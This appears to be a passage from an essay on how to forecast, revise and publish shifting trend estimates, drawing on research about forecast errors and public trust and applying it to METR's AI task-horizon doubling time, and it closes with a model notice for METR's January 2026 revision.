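Damping would have removed most of a huge error for chips, but it would have turned a nearly perfect forecast for solar into a poor one. Gardner and McKenzie saw the same danger in a rival method that damped every series according to its noise. Its forecasts fell well below the data when the trend was strong, and a few of its errors were extremely large. The International Energy Agency's flat lines for yearly solar additions were an extreme case of damping, equivalent to a φ of zero.

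Damping can't correct a bad starting point either. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute, extended from AlphaGo Zero, would have overestimated GPT-3's training compute about 300-fold. With a φ of 0.9, the overestimate would still have been about 100-fold.

For METR's horizons, the same φ would lower next year's expected growth from 2.48 doublings to 2.23 and the one-year forecast from 30 hours to 25. Whether to apply it depends on what is likely to happen to the sources of growth. Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years, which is a reason to damp, but AI's growing contribution to research is a reason not to. Damping a one-year forecast isn't worth debating, but mild damping seems reasonable for forecasts several years ahead.

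### Wider margins of error

Published margins of error are too narrow even in physics. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which turned out to be wrong by three standard deviations because Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Six measurements of a property of subatomic particles agreed reasonably well until 1973, but later ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Across 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the later values fell outside intervals that should have missed only 2%.

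Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016) used 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities to compare pairs of measurements of the same quantity, dividing each difference by the pair's combined standard error. If the stated uncertainties were right, 95% of the differences would be smaller than 1.96 standard errors. Covering 95% took 3.5 standard errors in medicine, 3.7 in particle physics and 7.2 for physical constants. Large disagreements usually came from problems that affected a whole experiment, which more data from the same equipment would not have removed.

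Stated uncertainty ranges are too narrow for physical measurements, and even more so for projections. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, compared the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 133 countries, and the US government's energy projections for 1990, with the outcomes. The fitted formula implies that a 95% interval should be about twice as wide as stated for physical measurements and about four times as wide for these projections. The factor of four is less certain because the forecasters published "low" and "high" cases without probabilities, and Shlyakhter assumed that each pair covered 68% of outcomes.

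Widening the margins matters most for unlikely outcomes. One model's stated margins implied a chance of about five in a million that the sea would rise by more than 150 cm by 2050. Widening them by the factor for physical measurements raised that chance to 1.8%.

An organisation with a long forecasting record can use its own past errors instead of borrowing a factor. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) explains how the US Federal Reserve does this. It takes the past 20 years of forecasts by six groups, including its own policymakers and staff, and computes the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) for each forecast length. The outcome should fall within that distance of a new forecast about 70% of the time. For unemployment three years ahead, the error was about two percentage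 points, so a forecast of 5% gives a range of 3% to 7%.

The record of past errors has to include bad years to be useful. Forecast errors for growth and unemployment were much larger in 1996–2015 than in 1988–2007, mainly because of the financial crisis. But relying on a 20-year window that contains one crisis means assuming that such crises come every 20 years. Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because their errors were typically correlated at 0.85 to 0.98.

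Reifschneider and Tulip also adjusted the recorded growth figures for later changes in how statisticians define the economy's output, to avoid blaming forecasters for those changes. Someone who forecasts METR's next published doubling time should instead keep revisions caused by new tasks in the record, because changes to METR's tasks are one of the main things that could make that forecast wrong.

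METR has made too few comparable revisions to calculate its own factor for widening margins. If versions 1.0 and 1.1 shared half of their evidence, their stated margins implied a typical revision of about 0.29 doublings a year. The actual revision was 0.58, twice as large. One case proves little, but this ratio matches the factor for physical measurements. Doubling the forecaster's margin around a doubling time of 147 days widens the 95% interval from 124–181 days to 107–235 days. Only the wider interval would have included November's figure of 110 days.

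Shlyakhter recommends applying the factor at the end and stating it clearly, so that readers can undo it. Doubling only METR's margin before weighing the evidence would halve METR's weight to 32%, as though only METR could be overconfident. People also tend to be too sure of their own estimates, even after a warning, so doubling both margins is fairer, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

### The case against an extra step

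After METR's January revision, a forecaster might have assumed that the next revision would shift the estimate as much again in the same direction. For the trend since 2023, that rule would have given a doubling time of 108 days, almost exactly what METR reported in November. For the trend since 2024, it would have given 75 days, which is much too short. Because the rule's accuracy depends so heavily on the start date, its one success is very weak evidence that it works.

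Even a long and statistically significant bias may not justify a correction. Reifschneider and Tulip found that forecasts of short-term American interest rates had been too high for decades. From 1996 to 2015, forecasts made a little over three years ahead were too high by an average of 1.8 percentage points, which was unlikely to be due to chance. They still advised centring the bands on the current forecasts, because forecasters should learn from their mistakes and surveys showed that long-run interest rate forecasts had already fallen a lot since the early 1990s. Subtracting the old bias from those lower forecasts might have corrected the same mistake twice.

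That argument depends on forecasters learning, which the International Energy Agency did not do for many years. An extra step makes sense when a reader can name the fault in a method, confirm that the latest estimate still contains it, and work out its size. The agency's flat solar projections met all three conditions for years, regardless of how large its last revision was.

A long record of comparable revisions could also justify an extra step, but a forecaster should shrink that step to allow for the record's uncertainty. Suppose past revisions suggest that errors average half the size of the last revision, in the same direction, with a standard error of 0.5. Suppose also that in similar series this fraction is usually within about 0.25 of zero. Precision weighting then gives the record a weight of 20%, which cuts the fraction from 0.5 to 0.1. After the January revision, the extra step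 would have been 0.06 doublings a year, which would have shortened the forecaster's doubling time from 147 days to 144.

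## How to publish a trend that keeps shifting

Most people who learn that a forecaster has revised a forecast expect another revision in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, found this in five experiments and named it the trend effect. In one, 62 students in Oslo read about an invented climate scientist who had published forecasts for the year 2100, first in 2000 and again in 2013. Everyone saw the same latest forecast, but half learned that it was higher than the first and half that it was lower. They then guessed what the scientist would forecast in another ten years.

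| Forecast | First figure | Latest figure | Average guess at the next | Expected the revision to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level rise | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50 cm | 64% |
| Sea level rise | 60 cm | 40 cm | 37 cm | 53% |
| Chance of 3 °C of warming | 60% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| Chance of 3 °C of warming | 80% | 70% | 62% | 66% |

Only 16% of the answers kept the latest figure, which Hohle and Teigen consider the most rational choice.

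Hohle and Teigen tested whether readers expect further revisions because they suspect human experts of revising too cautiously. They told about half of a group of 243 Americans that a computer model had produced the forecasts. The trend effect remained, with 68% expecting the revision to continue, compared with 73% for a human expert. These readers could still have been right, since a computer model built on a bad assumption can also need one correction after another, as the International Energy Agency's solar projections did, but they knew of no such fault in this model.

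In an experiment about earthquake risk, participants most often guessed that there would be a further change as large as the last one. METR's January 2026 revision cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, to 131 days. Readers who reacted the same way would expect the next revision to cut it to 97 days.

Hohle and Teigen suggest that people treat a changed forecast as if the quantity being forecast had changed. If the sea had actually risen by 20 cm, it would make sense to expect it to rise further. Readers make the same mistake when they take a remeasured doubling time as evidence that AI has just sped up. The experiments gave people almost no reasons for the revisions, so stating the cause might weaken the effect.

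### Revisions, ranges and trust

Forecasters sometimes delay a revision for fear of looking unreliable. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was receding, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

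In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested whether consistency is worth this risk. Students used snow forecasts from Monday and Tuesday to advise schools on whether to close on Wednesday. Tuesday's forecast sometimes differed from Monday's, and the actual snowfall sometimes differed from Tuesday's forecast. The students rated their trust on a six-point scale.

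| Experiment | Students | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when the forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 points | 0.42 points |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 points | 0.39 points |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 points | 0.45 points |

Changing a forecast reduced students' trust somewhat, but less than getting it wrong did. In the first two experiments, students trusted a forecast that changed and turned out right more than one that stayed the same and turned out wrong. In the third, the difference was too small to rule out chance. That was also the only experiment in which every change crossed the six-inch threshold for closing a school, so a revision may reduce trust more when it reverses a decision.

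These students showed little sign of the trend effect. When the two forecasts differed, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, and an extra inch in Monday's raised them by about 0.1. If they had been extrapolating the change between forecasts, a higher Monday forecast would have lowered their estimates. They were predicting the snow rather than the next forecast, and they learned the outcome every time. Readers of a doubling time rarely get such feedback, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the result gives publishers little reason to hold back a better estimate.

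Publishers may also worry that a range will make their figures look weak, but in one experiment readers trusted a figure with a range about as much as one without. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One version of the unemployment text said that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third instead added that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.5 out of 7 with no uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The difference between 4.5 and 4.3 could easily have been chance.

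Van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments and found that giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. The range made no measurable difference to trust in the people who produced the number. They also ran a test on the BBC News website, where some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those readers considered the figure less certain than readers who saw no range did, but no less trustworthy.

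These figures were about the present, whereas people mostly use growth rates to look ahead. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested figures for both current and projected COVID-19 deaths on 2,309 people in Britain. Numerical ranges had little effect on trust in either case. But Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a range for future deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists.

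Some loss of trust in a number can also be healthy, because someone who learns that a doubling time has a wide margin of error should rely on it less. The more important finding for a publisher is that stating a range hardly affects trust in the source.

A range may even protect that trust when a revision comes. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective, and the other that it was between 50% and 70% effective because the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. The two groups trusted the speaker equally at first. Then they read that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the single figure, even though 40%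 was outside the stated range too. The range may not account for the whole difference, because the announcement with the range also explained why the estimate was imprecise and used more cautious language throughout.

### Keeping every vintage

Statistical offices have long experience of publishing numbers that they expect to change. Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, note that they and central banks increasingly publish revision triangles and real-time databases. A revision triangle is a table with a row for each publication date and a column for each period that the data describe. This one uses the invented drones, with ranges in kilometres. In year 7 a new drone flies 128 km and engineers also correct the first drone's range:

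| Published in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | | | 13.3 months |
| Year 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | | 12 months |
| Year 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 9.6 months |

Each row shows the data as they stood at the time, and any change down a column is a remeasurement. The doubling time fell from 12 months to 9.6 in year 7, and readers can work out why from the table alone. Refitting the trend with the new drone but the old value for year 1 gives 10.5 months, so the new drone caused more than half of the fall and the correction caused the rest. For METR's series, the table would have a column for each AI model and a row for each version of the estimates.

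A real-time database, such as the one Croushore and Stark built for American statistics, stores the same vintages in machine-readable form. Researchers can use it to measure how large revisions usually are. Galvão and Mitchell compared first estimates of yearly British GDP growth from 1993 to 2013 with the figures four years later, and found that the revisions had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. That gives users a margin of error even though the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the figures, doesn't publish one for GDP. This margin covers only errors that later revisions correct.

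The Bank of England publishes fan charts, which show a forecast as shaded bands that widen into the future. The Bank also draws bands over the recent past, because statisticians are still revising those figures. In the August 2017 charts, the bands for GDP growth were almost as wide one quarter back as one quarter ahead.

A fan chart of AI time horizons would also have to be wide at its starting point. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in version 1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is 2.1 doublings. The interval for the growth rate since 2023 adds only 1.1 doublings of spread over a year. For a one-year projection, uncertainty about what AI can do today therefore matters more than uncertainty about how fast it is improving, and a chart that extends a single line from the latest point leaves out that larger uncertainty.

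### What people make of an uncertain GDP figure

Galvão and Mitchell also tested how the British public reads these figures. They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in November 2018, when the latest estimate of yearly growth was 1.5%, and more than 4,000 in August 2020, when it was −21.7%. A control group saw something close to the ONS's usual press release. Other groups saw the same figure with a caveat in words, a numerical interval or a chart of the uncertainty.

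People knew that the figure was uncertain but misjudged how uncertain. When asked for the highest and lowest growth that would not surprise them, the typical person in the control group, which saw no stated margin, gave a range of one percentage point in 2018 and ten in 2020. A standard deviation of 0.8 implies a 95% interval about three points wide, so people were overconfident in a calm year and far too uncertain in a crisis. In 2020, the numerical displays made people's ranges much narrower.

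The survey also asked for the chance that growth in 2018 had been between 1.2% and 1.8%. The right answer was about 30%, but only about a tenth of the control group picked it from seven options, fewer than if they had guessed at random. Showing a bell curve raised that share by six or seven percentage points, but more than 80% of people still chose the wrong answer. Putting "about" in front of the figure had little effect.

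In 2020 some people saw a chart that the ONS had designed, with an interval around every estimate in the historical series. Unlike the other numerical displays, it did not bring people's stated probabilities measurably closer to the right ones. METR's chart is similar, with an error bar on every AI model. Readers may take in an interval more easily when it is attached only to the number they want.

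The displays had little effect on whether people blamed revisions on mistakes or vested interests. About a quarter of the control group suspected vested interests.

### METR's practice

METR's chart has reached a much wider audience than most technical estimates. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described techno-optimists using it to claim that human-level AI was close, and people worried about AI safety using it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. The article noted that the chart measures neither lost jobs nor the chance of an AI takeover, and repeated MIT Technology Review's description of it as "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Derek Thompson reported that Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine people were "reading too much into the graph".

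METR has explained most of these points itself. On its chart page, it explains, for example, that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. In its note on limitations, METR adds that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. It also says there is little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But people repeat the numbers without the explanations. Newsroom America, for example, got the original doubling time wrong.

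A clearer notice would not address criticism of the estimates themselves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, for example, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample.

Compared with the practice of statistical offices, METR does well on openness and less well on keeping track of changes:

| Practice | What METR provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
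| Archive | Data and code for versions 1.0 and 1.1 | A new version number for the March 2026 correction |
| Change log | Dated entries since March 2025 | The effect of each change on the doubling time |
| Old and new values together | Doubling times, task counts and the horizons of individual models | Intervals for the trends since 2024; old and new trends fitted to the same models |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for each model and for most trends; a warning above 16 hours | A range for projections |

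In August 2026 the log on METR's chart page had 17 entries. Fifteen were for new AI models, and none covered the January change of tasks, the largest revision, which the page records only in its description of version 1.1. The full entry for 3 March is "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." METR reported in a separate note how much that correction lowered recent horizons. Because METR kept the name version 1.1 after the correction, people who quoted it in February and in April could give different horizons for the same AI, with nothing to show which was newer. Few readers will try to recover the old values from METR's public code repository, though a patient one probably could.

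The announcement of version 1.1 is much better. METR put the old and new doubling times side by side, tested how much of the change came from new software, and acknowledged that few of its longest tasks had measured human completion times.

The 16-hour warning is well placed because it appears on the chart, where readers look up horizons. Vague caveats make readers trust a number less, which is appropriate here.

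METR did not say in its January announcement what the new growth rate meant for its earlier projections. The note on limitations, from around the same time, still cites the original projection that AI would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Even on the slow trend of one doubling every 196 days, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, AI would reach that length in 2028. Readers who care more about dates than doubling times had to work this out themselves.

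### A model notice

A short notice that others can copy in full would prevent some of these problems. The example below, for METR's January 2026 revision, states the cause early because people tend to mistake a changed estimate for a change in the world. It also says that the next revision could move the estimate in either direction. Nobody has shown that these two sentences would prevent the trend effect, but they are easy to add.

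The projections start from METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, which are 289 minutes (old) and 320 minutes (new). The range combines METR's intervals for the new horizon and the new growth rate, as though their errors were independent. It leaves out chance variation in future progress, so it is described in the notice as measurement error alone.

> As of 29 January 2026, METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) among leading models released from 2023 to November 2025. The previous estimate was 165 days (129 to 211). METR added and corrected test tasks, then re-tested 14 models. Most of the change comes from lower estimates for two GPT-4 models from 2023, so it is not evidence that AI sped up in recent months. If the trend continues for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, that length will reach about 37 hours in November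 2026, compared with 22 hours under the previous estimates. Measurement error alone could put it anywhere from 18 to 93 hours. New models, harder tasks or measured human times for the longest tasks could change the estimate again, in either direction.
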